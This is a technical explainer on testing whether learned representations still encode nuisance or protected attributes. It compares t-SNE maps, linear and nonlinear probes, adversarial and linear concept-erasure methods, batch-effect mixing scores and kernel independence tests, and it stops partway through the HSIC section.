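Heiter, Kang and colleagues (2023) found in *Revised Conditional t-SNE* that conditional t-SNE breaks down when the known labels already form clear clusters in the original data, which is when it would be most useful. This is probably because points with different labels then have almost no similarity to pull them together. Their revision stores each point's neighbours with the same label separately from those with other labels. It worked on synthetic data but did not always bring the expected improvement on real data with differences between laboratory batches.

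A simpler remedy is to map one class at a time. In a map of only the 7s, differences between digits cannot affect the layout, which leaves only the angle and other differences between 7s. The perplexity should be lower than on the full map, since 30 neighbours are a much larger fraction of 1,000 images than of 10,000. Ten maps give ten chances of seeing a pattern by luck, so each needs a comparison with shuffled colours. Mapping one class at a time does not solve the problem of dimension, because the two groups in the earlier calculation were hard to see even without target clusters.

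### How much variance a feature gets

How easily a probe can read a variable and how much of the representation's variance the variable explains are different quantities. For two equally common groups, the share of variance explained is

(δ²/4) / (δ²/4 + V),

where δ is the distance between the group averages and V is the variance within a group, added up over all coordinates. In the earlier example, this is 4/(4 + 16), or 20%, in 16 dimensions, and 4/(4 + 2,048), or 0.2%, in 2,048. The probe's accuracy is 97.7% in both.

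Trained networks also give some features far more variance than others that are just as easy to decode. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two independent features of strings of zeros and ones, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new strings.

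The network's last layer before the output had 64 units. The network computes both answers from this layer with a linear function, so a linear probe could also read both features perfectly. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in this layer and the hard one only about 5%.

In a plot of the first two principal components, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one, and it stayed there until they kept at least four. With each additional easy feature that they trained a network to output, the hard feature appeared one component later.

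t-SNE did better than PCA at first. With one easy feature, the map showed clear clusters for both features. With four easy features, the map had many more clusters, and the hard feature would have been difficult to identify if the points had not already carried its labels. Someone who colours a map by a known nuisance has those labels, which is an advantage. But a nuisance that splits dozens of small clusters can still look like a general mixture of colours unless the reader zooms in.

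Part of the gap in variance arises because networks learn the easy feature first. When the researchers trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest seems to arise because a complex feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads its variance over several patterns. A feature present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%.

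The hard feature affected the network's output despite its low variance. Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted multiples of the average difference between representations with and without the feature. This flipped the network's output for the hard feature without changing its output for the easy one, and it took a smaller change than flipping the output for the easy feature did.

These experiments used features that the networks were trained to output, so they don't measure how much variance an unneeded nuisance receives. The pattern isn't universal either. When networks were trained to output an object's colour, texture and shape, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks. In ResNets, which add connections that skip layers, shape accounted for the most, although it was learned last. Adding two irrelevant objects to the image reversed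 this result. We therefore can't assume that a nuisance will have low variance, or that an easily readable one will stand out on a plot.

The same problem affects methods that compare two encoders by whether they place the same inputs at similar distances from each other. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. By such a measure, an encoder that still faintly encodes a nuisance variable could look almost identical to one that has discarded it.

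### A grouped map beside a probe at chance

Sometimes points group by colour in the t-SNE plot even though the probe does no better than guessing. In that case, the probe has missed the nuisance variable, unless something went wrong with the plot.

A linear probe misses a nuisance that lies on a ring or follows an exclusive-or pattern. Suppose an encoder places pages turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees at the four corners of a square, in that order, and the nuisance is whether a page is vertical (0 or 180) or sideways (90 or 270). Vertical pages are then at two opposite corners and sideways pages at the other two, which is an exclusive-or pattern. Both groups have the same average, so logistic regression fails, as it did for the encoder that output −1 or 1 for turned digits. A t-SNE map can still show four clean clusters, each in one colour, and a probe with a hidden layer can separate the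 two groups.

A nuisance can also change how widely the representations spread without moving their centre. Arora and colleagues studied two Gaussian clouds with the same centre, where the outer one is 1.5 to 10 times as wide. They proved that the early phase of t-SNE gathers most of the inner cloud into a visible cluster. Logistic regression fails here because the clouds share a centre. A nearest-neighbour probe can also fail. According to *Robust nearest-neighbor methods for classifying high-dimensional data* (2009), when there are many dimensions, points from both clouds tend to be closer to points in the narrower one, so the probe assigns them all to it. A nonlinear probe that learns to measure distance from the centre would succeed.

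In some fairness research, a linear probe has performed at chance while a nonlinear probe succeeded. *FairSplit* (2026) divides a representation into a part meant to hold a sensitive attribute and a part meant to be free of it. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, a linear probe on the second part performed at chance. With representations from frozen CLIP image encoders, its balanced accuracy was 50% to 64%. A probe with two hidden layers recovered the attribute in every setting. These results are consistent with the method's guarantee, which covers only linear classifiers, but they show that the attribute was not removed.

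Too little training data can have the same effect as the wrong kind of probe. In the earlier example, suppose a probe estimates the shift by subtracting the average of n/2 turned training images from that of n/2 upright ones. Its expected accuracy is about

Φ(8 / √(16 + 4d/n)),

where Φ(t) is the share of a Gaussian below t standard deviations. In 2,048 dimensions, this is 97.4% with 10,000 training images, 79% with 100 and 65% with 20. With only 20 test images, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so 65% would be hard to distinguish from guessing. Poor training, for example on coordinates that nobody standardised, can also leave a probe at chance.

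The map, rather than the probe, may be misleading. UMAP has a supervised mode that uses labels to position the points, and a map made with the nuisance labels can show groups that the representation doesn't contain. With few points, colours can also group by chance. To find out which check is wrong, a researcher can make a new map without labels, from a fixed seed, and test whether a point's neighbours on the map, excluding copies of the same source image, predict its nuisance value better than they predict shuffled values. If they do, the representation depends on the nuisance and the researcher needs a better probe.

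### The four combinations

The 2,048-dimensional example could produce a t-SNE map with evenly mixed colours even though a linear probe was right 97.7% of the time, so mixed colours alone don't prove independence. Researchers sometimes treat them as proof. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) presents t-SNE maps from a method for making predictions fairer, coloured by attributes such as race and gender. It concludes that the representations are independent of the sensitive attribute because the two colours look evenly distributed.

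A successful probe shows that the nuisance variable is present in the representation, but not that the model uses it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that two tasks can use the same features with different weights. A new output layer may therefore predict a patient's race from a disease model's features, even if race has no bearing on how the model's own output layer combines them.

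Even when both checks find nothing, a model could in principle still be using the nuisance variable. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. If both checks miss a nuisance variable in a trained encoder, the reason is much more likely to be that the probe is weak or the variable is low-variance.

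The table assumes that the nuisance is balanced and independent of the target, that the probe's accuracy was measured on new source images, and that nobody used the nuisance labels to make or choose the map.

| Colours on the t-SNE map | Probe accuracy | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | Above chance | The representation encodes the nuisance, and it affects which points are neighbours. The accuracy gives a minimum for the amount of information, but the gaps on the map don't measure it. |
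| Mixed | Above chance | The representation encodes the nuisance, but distances reflect it weakly or other differences dominate the map. The 0.338 for the rotated digits may be such a case, although its map showed other angles. |
| Grouped | At chance | If the grouping exceeds that of shuffled colours, the representation encodes the nuisance and the probe missed it. A nonlinear probe, standardised coordinates or more training data may recover it. |
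| Mixed | At chance | Neither check found the nuisance. This counts against a nuisance that dominates the distances or that this kind of probe reads easily, but doesn't establish that the nuisance is gone. |

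## Experiments in which probes gave the wrong answer

Some methods for removing an attribute, such as CAI, train the encoder against an adversary, a probe trained alongside it. Several experiments show that the representation often still encodes the attribute even when the adversary's accuracy is at chance. Other work shows the opposite error, in which a probe appears to detect an attribute but is actually using information about the target.

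### An adversary at chance and a fresh probe above it

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders on two tasks, predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. The unwanted attributes were the author's race, gender and age, each with two values. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and words, so they largely reflect dialect. Each dataset had at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation. Every attribute was split evenly within each target class, so guessing an attribute gives 50% accuracy even when the target is known.

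During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture on the same tweets.

| Task and attribute | Fresh probe, encoder trained without an adversary | Fresh probe, encoder trained with an adversary | Task accuracy without and with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
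| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

With 10,000 tweets, the standard error is half a percentage point, so even 56.0% is about twelve standard errors above chance. The adversarial training removed some information about race, but it lowered the fresh probe's accuracy on gender by only 1.6 points.

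One possible explanation is overfitting, where the encoder and adversary remove the attribute from the training tweets but not from new ones. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training and testing new probes on separate parts of the training tweets. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute had not been fully removed even from those tweets. A probe predicted race with 59.7% accuracy on another 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, compared with 56.0% on the original evaluation tweets.

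Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. Using five adversaries at once lowered the fresh probe's accuracy for race on the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. Larger adversaries sometimes made the leakage worse. When the adversary for age had 5,000 hidden units, its own accuracy was within a percentage point of chance, but a fresh probe reached 60.2%, slightly more than the 59.4% for an encoder trained with no adversary.

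In a few settings the fresh probe scored well below 50%, for example 42.8% for gender. Elazar and Goldberg counted these results as leakage too, because reversing every guess about a two-valued attribute would give above-chance accuracy (57.2% for gender).

### Why beating one adversary doesn't remove the information

The encoder's training objective favors a low task loss and a high adversary loss. In practice, a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary implements this by passing the representation forward unchanged and multiplying the gradient that flows back to the encoder by a negative number. At each step, the reversed gradient therefore moves the encoder in the direction that most increases the current adversary's loss.

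An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an encoder marks one group of authors with +1 and the other with −1, and the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 90%. Its loss is 0.15 bits per tweet. There are two ways to raise this loss:

- If the encoder assigns the marks at random, the adversary is right half the time and its average loss is 1.74 bits.
- If the encoder swaps the two marks, the adversary is always wrong and its loss is 3.32 bits.

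Swapping the marks gives the higher loss, although it keeps all the information. The adversary then learns the new marks, the encoder swaps them back, and the cycle repeats. Over many swaps the adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, but a new probe trained on the frozen encoder would be right every time.

A real encoder is unlikely to swap so neatly, but the gradient has a more general limitation. If the adversary is linear with weights w, its gradient with respect to each representation always points along w. This gradient doesn't push the encoder to remove information in other directions until w turns towards them, and by then the encoder may have moved some information elsewhere.

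Elazar and Goldberg didn't establish which mechanism operated in their encoders, but they saw the adversary's accuracy fluctuate around 50% and identified rare words as one likely contributor. Tweets whose race label the fresh probes consistently predicted correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed. A rare word gets few updates during training, so its vector may keep an association with one group. Restarting the adversary at intervals, or giving it a head start over the encoder, worked no better than the other fixes.

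The adversary's final accuracy therefore measures how training went. Testing whether the nuisance variable has been removed requires training a new probe on the frozen encoder. In a more extreme case, with the faces in the previous studies of rotation, a new probe predicted pose with 98% accuracy after adversarial training.

### What linear removal guarantees

Another group of methods leaves the encoder alone and edits its output. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) is the repeated erasure mentioned earlier, which removes the direction a linear probe found, trains a new probe and continues until the probes fail. If w stands for a probe's weights, each round replaces every representation z with

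z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w.

Then w·z′ is zero for every input, so that probe gives everyone the same answer, but a new one may still find another direction.

LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, uses a formula to remove linearly decodable information about an attribute in one step. It makes the average representation the same for every value of the attribute. Pont and Garth express this condition as zero covariance between the edited representation and the attribute. When it holds exactly, no linear probe trained with a standard loss can do better than a constant guess. LEACE also removes very little from the representation, at most K − 1 dimensions for an attribute with K values, or four dimensions for five rotation angles.

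LEACE guarantees only that the groups have the same average representation, so a nonlinear probe can still separate groups that differ in spread. Suppose turning images shifts the first coordinate of their representations and raises the standard deviation of an independent second coordinate from 1 to 3, while the second coordinate's average stays at zero. LEACE removes the shift and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. If both coordinates are Gaussian and half the images are turned, a probe that classifies an image as turned whenever its second coordinate is more than 1.57 from zero is still right 74% of the time.

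A linear probe is almost certain to perform at chance after LEACE. This result confirms that the edit worked as designed on new data, but it gives no evidence about what a nonlinear probe could recover.

### Newer methods and stronger probes

Recent methods try to make the groups' whole distributions match. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, present one called LEOPARD. It projects the representations onto a smaller number of dimensions, chosen so that the groups become hard to tell apart. It measures the remaining difference by maximum mean discrepancy:

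MMD² = (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions using the similarity between pairs of vectors, which here is a Gaussian function of the distance between them. With unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With limited data and an imperfect search, a low MMD is weaker evidence that they match. NN+MMD, one of the methods tried on the rotated digits, penalised MMD and still had a nuisance accuracy well above chance.

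LEOPARD works better if LEACE first removes the differences in averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested this combination on Bias in Bios, a set of about 400,000 short biographies, with profession as the target and gender as the unwanted attribute. A nonlinear probe predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy before removal and 55.9% after LEOPARD had reduced the BERT representations from 768 dimensions to 150. Always guessing "male" would give 53.5%. Accuracy on the 28 professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

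Description length is a second measure, and it is higher when an attribute is harder for a probe to learn. A 50-dimensional version of LEOPARD had a lower gender accuracy than FaRM, an earlier method (54.1% against 58.8%), but FaRM had a longer description length (237 kilobits against 194). LEOPARD therefore hid gender better as measured by accuracy, and FaRM did as measured by description length.

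Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used stronger probes and found more leakage from earlier methods. For each edited representation, they trained a network with two hidden layers from three random starts and a support vector machine (SVM) with seven settings. The SVM used a Gaussian kernel, which allows very irregular boundaries. They reported the highest accuracy of the ten runs. This slightly overstates the leakage when there is none, but that is the safer error when testing removal.

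The best earlier method they tried on the BERT biographies left gender accuracy 8 points above the majority share. KRaM was one of those earlier methods, and Saillenfest and Lemberger had measured less than 3 points for it, using the standard network from a popular software library as their probe. The two teams may have trained KRaM differently, so the difference in probes may not explain the whole gap.

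The clearest false negative comes from one of Akbari and colleagues' trials. They trained a single deep encoder to remove gender, and their network probes did no better than chance on its output, but an SVM on the same representations reached about 80% accuracy. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, the networks did about as well as the SVM. The original representations still encoded gender, but the networks had failed to learn to extract it.

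Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, removes the attribute gradually. It trains a series of small encoders to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence, and rearranges the representation between rounds so that useful information is easier to keep. It brought the accuracy of all ten probes close to the majority share. Akbari and colleagues also checked whether a network with five hidden layers could fit the labels of its own training data, and its accuracy there fell to near chance. If a flexible probe can't memorise the attribute, the groups probably overlap closely. But their earlier trial shows that a network can also fail because it is hard to train, so this check should be used together with the SVM.

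Akbari and colleagues chose not to use t-SNE or UMAP to judge whether groups overlap because they consider such plots unreliable for high-dimensional data. Saillenfest and Lemberger show t-SNE maps in which male-biased and female-biased words mix after gender information is removed, but they present the maps as illustrations alongside the probe results.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, lose less information about the target when they erase an attribute. They train an encoder and a decoder on existing representations. The decoder receives the attribute separately and must rebuild the original representation, so the encoder need not store the attribute but must keep everything else. A penalty on HSIC removes what remains of the attribute. The table compares results for the BERT biographies.

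| Method | Gender accuracy (about 99% before, 54% by always guessing the majority) | Profession accuracy (about 80% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | About 56% | About 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | About 56% | About 61% |
| Simai and colleagues' autoencoder, strong setting | 54.7% | 72.3% |

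Simai and colleagues probed Obliviator and their own method with a network of five hidden layers and reported the highest gender accuracy from three starts. The LEOPARD figures are averages over five runs of a weaker probe, so a stronger one might predict gender more accurately. Simai and colleagues also trained their method with five random seeds and reported the run with the best trade-off, which makes their result look somewhat better than a typical run.

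They then tried other probes on tweets from the same source as Elazar and Goldberg's race data, with mention as the target. A network with four hidden layers predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, an SVM with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour probe with 57.3%, where guessing gives 50.1%. The nearest-neighbour probe was the best of the three here but had done badly on race in the chest X-rays, so no type of probe is reliably the strongest.

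With sentiment as the target, all three probes scored within about a point of the majority share of 63.1%, but a direct test of independence still found a link between representation and race. Simai and colleagues compared the measured HSIC with its values after shuffling the race labels 500 times, and repeated this on 20 separate samples. If representation and race were independent, the test would reject independence in about one sample in 20 by chance. It rejected none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, four of those with 2,000 and ten of those with 5,000. The probes therefore gave a false negative, though the trace they missed was faint and took thousands of tweets to detect.

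Simai and colleagues trained probes to predict from a language model's internal states whether the prompt was toxic. After an edit that matched the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic states, fresh probes were right 71.3% of the time, down from 86.8%. When the researchers reversed the edit using its known formula, accuracy rose to 84.9%. If a company published both its representations and its method, others could reverse the edit in the same way, so the 71.3% figure would understate how well they could predict toxicity.

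### When a probe reads the target instead

In all these cases the probe missed an attribute that the representation encoded. A probe can also give a false positive when the attribute correlates with the target, as in the earlier example where income alone predicted age with 70% accuracy. Suppose a representation holds only the sentiment of a tweet, and men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. A probe for gender can then be right 80% of the time. If men had written half of each, it would be right 50% of the time.

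The probe correctly shows that the representation and gender are statistically dependent, but it is wrong to conclude that the encoder detects signs of gender in the writing. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) make this distinction in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, where a feature derives from an attribute only if changing the attribute, and with it the input, would change the feature. In the tweet example, a man and a woman who wrote equally cheerful tweets would get the same representation.

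Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe for an attribute can use target features even when they don't improve its accuracy. Their lemma covers representations that divide cleanly into target features and attribute features, where a linear probe can classify every training example correctly from the attribute features alone. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A probe that uses only attribute features has a few training examples closest to its boundary. If the target features also separate the two attribute values among these examples, the maximum-margin probe trained on all the features will give the target features some weight.

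Four points are enough to show how. Each has one target feature and one attribute feature.

| Point | Target feature | Attribute feature | Attribute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | B |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | B |

The sign of the attribute feature classifies all four points correctly, and the sign of the target feature only two. A probe that uses only the attribute feature has a margin of 1, set by points 1 and 2. Giving both features equal weight moves the boundary away from these points and closer to points 3 and 4, which started farther away. All four points are still classified correctly, and each is now √2 (about 1.41) from the boundary. This is the largest possible margin, so the trained probe relies on the target feature as much as on the attribute feature.

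The lemma shows that the weight isn't zero, but it may still be small, and real representations don't divide so cleanly. However, the effect isn't limited to unusual probes, because training with the usual logistic loss also approaches the maximum-margin solution if the training data are linearly separable and training continues long enough.

### How a misdirected probe damages the target

The error matters most when a removal method relies on the probe. On the four points, one step of INLP would remove the direction in which both features grow together, leaving only the difference between the two features. Points 1 and 2 would then coincide, so their opposite targets could no longer be told apart. Points 3 and 4 would remain far apart, so their attribute could still be read.

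Kumar and colleagues prove that later steps can't repair such damage, and that after enough steps INLP can reduce the whole representation to zero. In experiments on synthetic data, tweets and pairs of sentences, INLP removed more of the target features as the correlation grew, until the main classifier did no better than chance. When they started from classifiers that didn't use the attribute, INLP either made the classifiers use it or lowered their accuracy.

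Researchers often test whether a model uses an attribute by removing the attribute with INLP and checking whether the model gets worse. This test can give the wrong answer because INLP may also remove target features, which can make the model worse even if it doesn't use the attribute.

Pont and Garth tested LEACE on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs. The target is whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the unwanted attribute is the background, which usually matches the bird. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 57% with the original representation to 14% after LEACE. It was 74% when they first used their own method to reduce the overlap between target and attribute features and then applied LEACE.

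Even a removal method that doesn't depend on a linear probe loses more task accuracy when the removed attribute is strongly correlated with the task label. Akbari and colleagues used Obliviator to reduce the accuracy of predicting race to 55% in sets of tweets with different degrees of imbalance. When race was evenly split within each sentiment class, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When the split was 80 to 20, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Part of this loss is unavoidable because race and sentiment are correlated in the unbalanced data.

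Probe accuracy can't establish whether the unwanted attribute was removed, so Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score, which is meant to show whether the final classifier still relies on that attribute.

### Balanced data and probes within each class

Balancing a probe's training and test data prevents it from using the target to predict the nuisance variable. Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on unbalanced tweets, with an 80 to 20 split by race within each sentiment class. They trained and tested the probes on balanced tweets, where a probe that recognised only sentiment would score 50%. The probe's accuracy for race was 73.5%, compared with 64.5% for the encoder trained on balanced tweets. The correlation between race and sentiment had therefore made the encoder store more information about race itself.

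Both the training and the test data for the probe need to be balanced. Balancing only the test data is meant to avoid a false positive but may cause a false negative, because the probe can learn the shortcut in training and then score close to 50% even though the representation holds plenty of other information about the attribute.

Researchers can also probe within each target class. They train one probe on the positive tweets and another on the negative ones, and compare each with the most common attribute value in its class. The target is constant within a class, so knowing it can't help. Averaged over the classes, the information that such probes look for is the conditional mutual information I(Z;N|Y), where Z is the representation, N the nuisance or attribute and Y the target. It relates to the ordinary mutual information by

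I(Z;N) ≤ I(Y;N) + I(Z;N|Y).

The first term on the right is what the target alone reveals about the attribute, and the second is what the representation adds.

Each separate probe has less training data, which makes false negatives more likely. With ten digits and 10,000 images, each probe trains on about 1,000. Another option is to train one probe on the representation and the true target, and a second on the target alone. If the first predicts the attribute better on new data, the representation contains information about the attribute that the target doesn't provide.

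Probing within classes can also expose a nuisance that a single linear probe misses. Suppose one coordinate of the representation shows which way a digit is turned, but a positive value means left for even digits and right for odd ones. A linear probe trained on this coordinate across all digits does no better than guessing, because the two signs cancel. A probe trained on one digit at a time predicts the direction perfectly.

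### Digits that hide or reveal their angle

Knowing the digit doesn't help a probe predict the angle in the rotated digits, but some digits' shapes reveal more about the angle than others. A round 0 looks much the same at any angle, so no probe could predict its angle even from the pixels. A narrow 0 reveals its angle only up to a half-turn, while a 7 reveals its angle fully.

An average over all digits can therefore be the same for very different encoders. Jaiswal and colleagues reported a nuisance accuracy of 0.338 for their 2018 method, where chance is 0.20. The encoder might retain a little information about the angle for every digit. Or it might reveal the angle completely for about 17% of the images and not at all for the rest, because 0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.20 is about 0.34. A table of accuracy by digit, with the accuracy from raw pixels beside it, would distinguish the two cases.

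A probe for rotation angle can miss information about the digits 6 and 9 when the rotations include a half-turn, because an upright 6 looks like a 9 turned by 180 degrees. Suppose a dataset contains only these two digits, each upright half the time and upside down half the time, and an encoder records only whether the image looks like a 6 or a 9. Both shapes are equally common at both angles, so a probe trained on both digits scores 50%. Among true 6s, however, the shape determines the angle, so a probe trained only on them scores 100%.

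Both results are correct. The representation alone contains no information about the angle, but anyone who also knows the true digit can work it out. The ordinary probe is therefore the right one for measuring what a recipient could learn from the representation alone, while the probe within each class is appropriate if the recipient may also have the labels. Jaiswal and colleagues rotated their digits by at most 65 degrees, so this ambiguity doesn't affect their results.

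An experimenter might avoid the ambiguity by leaving all the 6s and 9s upright and turning the other eight digits by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, but this makes angle correlate with digit. Even if the encoder keeps only the digit, a probe can predict "upright" for every 6 and 9 and one of the other three angles for the rest. Its balanced accuracy is then 37.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Probing within each digit would give chance accuracy for the eight turned digits, which would show that the encoder kept nothing about the angle beyond what the digit implies.

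## Other tests that cover what plots and probes miss

A t-SNE plot and a probe can both miss a nuisance variable that the representation still encodes. Counting neighbours in the full representation, running kernel independence tests and rotating the input can each detect some of these cases.

### Counting neighbours

The neighbour count mentioned earlier can replace the judgement by eye that a coloured map requires. Take one copy of each source image at a random angle, find its k nearest neighbours in the full representation and calculate

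S = (1/nk) Σ_i (number of image i's k neighbours that share its angle),

where n is the number of images. If the representation is independent of five equally common angles, S will be about 0.20. To see how much it varies by luck, shuffle the angle labels many times, leave the neighbours as they are and recalculate S each time. With 10,000 images and ten neighbours each, the shuffled values would have a standard deviation below 0.002, so an S of 0.21 would be strong evidence that the representation encodes the angle. Nobody could see the difference between 20% and 21% in the colours of a map.

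The neighbour count uses the original distances, so the distortions of a two-dimensional plot don't affect it. But it gives every coordinate equal weight. In the earlier example with 2,048 coordinates, 58% of neighbours shared the nuisance value, compared with 50% by chance. That difference is easy to detect, but it would be hard to guess from it that a linear probe is right 97.7% of the time. The count can also miss a nuisance in a low-variance coordinate unless the researcher standardises the coordinates first.

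### Batch effects in single-cell biology

Biologists who combine cells from several laboratories face the same problem as someone checking an encoder. Their nuisance variable is the batch (the laboratory, machine or donor a cell came from), and their target is usually the cell type. They routinely colour t-SNE and UMAP maps by batch. Akhmetova, Eichhorn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* that a strong batch effect splits such a map because no cell has a near neighbour in another batch, so nothing pulls the batches together. Their variant, OT-tSNE, adds links between the batches. Its maps help people compare cells across batches, but they can't test for a leftover batch effect, and neither can conditional t-SNE maps made with the nuisance labels.

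Two common scores in this field are based on counting neighbours. The first is kBET, the k-nearest-neighbour batch-effect test. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* describes it as picking 10% of the cells at random and testing whether the mix of batches around each one differs from the mix in the whole dataset. The score is the share of neighbourhoods where the test finds a difference.

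Suppose an image in the rotated digits has 50 neighbours, and the five angles account for 18, 12, 9, 6 and 5 of them instead of the expected 10 each. The test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the angles, which gives 11.0. This is above 9.5, the usual cut-off for five categories, so the neighbourhood fails. If the angles were assigned randomly, about 5% of neighbourhoods would fail.

The second score is LISI, the local inverse Simpson's index:

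LISI = 1 / Σ_b p(b)²,

where p(b) is the share of neighbours from batch b. It works as an effective number of batches. In the example it is 4.1, on a scale from 1 (a single angle) to 5 (equal shares). Randomly assigned angles would give about 4.6 with 50 neighbours, because the shares are never exactly equal, so LISI also needs a comparison with shuffled labels. The standard version gives closer neighbours more weight, using a Gaussian with a perplexity of 30, much like the first step of t-SNE. *Online single-cell data integration through projecting heterogeneous datasets into a common cell-embedding* applies LISI to positions on a UMAP plot. A score calculated that way inherits the plot's distortions.

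Both scores can wrongly indicate a batch effect if the batches contain different proportions of cell types. Researchers therefore often run kBET within each cell type, just as they probe within each target class. *Systems spatiotemporal dynamics of traumatic brain injury at single-cell resolution reveals humanin* did this to confirm that there was no batch effect, and counted batches as well mixed if over 75% of neighbourhoods passed. About 95% would pass if there were no batch effect, so meeting that threshold can show that the effect is tolerably small, but not that it is absent.

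### What the batch-correction benchmark found

Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of these tools in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*. They applied 16 batch-correction methods to 13 tasks with over 1.2 million cells in total, and scored the results on 14 measures. Some, including kBET and LISI, measured how well the batches mixed, and others measured how much biological variation remained. On human immune cells, the best methods all merged the donors well, but Scanorama scored higher on kBET and LISI than scANVI and FastMNN, which had left some batch structure within one type of white blood cell.

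The main finding was that the methods that merged mouse and human immune cells also removed finer biological differences, to varying degrees. A similar trade-off appeared when the description of each cell changed instead of the method. Luecken and colleagues compared three such descriptions for data on which parts of the genome are accessible. The description that preserved the least biology (0.39, against about 0.60 for the other two) had the highest average score for batch removal (0.66, against 0.50 and 0.47).

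An encoder can therefore get a good mixing score by discarding everything. *Feature selection methods affect the performance of scRNA-seq data integration and querying* points out that a method can get a perfect batch score by mapping all cells to a single point. *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) leaves out one of the benchmark's standard batch scores, the drop in variance explained by batch after correction, because that score can't distinguish removing batch effects from removing all structure. For the digits, any mixing score needs to be reported with the digit accuracy.

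Adding measures of biology doesn't fully solve the problem. Wang, Leskovec and Regev (*Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, 2025) trained a simple three-layer network, Islander, directly on the cell-type labels. It beat all the established methods on the benchmark's combined score in 11 collections of human cells. But it split continuous families of cells into separate clusters, whose positions changed from one training run to the next.

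### How the mixing scores fail

In *CellMixS*, Lütge et al. (2021) tested eight scores on data where they controlled the batch effect. kBET and LISI were among the most sensitive to faint effects. But kBET reached its maximum while the effect was still weak, so it couldn't distinguish a moderate effect from a strong one. LISI changed noticeably when they removed 30% to 50% of one cell type from one batch, although the batch effect on the remaining cells was the same.

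kBET did worse in a more recent comparison. Laiho, Laitinen and colleagues (2026), in *Development and comparison of evaluation metrics for batch correction reveals performance differences*, removed a batch effect and then restored it in steps of 10%. They checked whether each score rose as the batch effect grew, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the order is always right. On two single-cell datasets, the correlation was 0.28 and 0.50 for kBET, but 0.99 and 0.98 for a simple count of neighbours from the same batch.

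They conclude that kBET fails to detect batch effects, but on the larger dataset it indicated one at every dose. The share of failed neighbourhoods was always close to 1, so kBET couldn't show how large the effect was. For a claim of removal, that is a less serious fault than missing the effect. The plain count may have done well because it used much larger neighbourhoods, equal to the average batch size (about 1,600 cells in the larger dataset), which made it barely a local test.

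Silhouette scores compare each group only with the nearest other group, a flaw that matters more for removal. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, show that a batch can therefore get a top mixing score by mixing with one other batch while staying far from the rest. In a collection of breast cells, the worst correction they compared scored best. Among the rotated digits, −45 degrees could mix with −22.5 and 22.5 with 45, and the silhouette score would be excellent even though the direction of rotation was obvious. LISI within each cell type, combined with a measure of preserved biology, ranked the corrections properly in all their datasets.

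### Kernel tests of independence

A neighbour count looks only at the closest points, while a kernel test uses every pair. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) asks whether images with similar representations also tend to have similar nuisance values. For n images it is

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ_ij K̃_ij L_ij.

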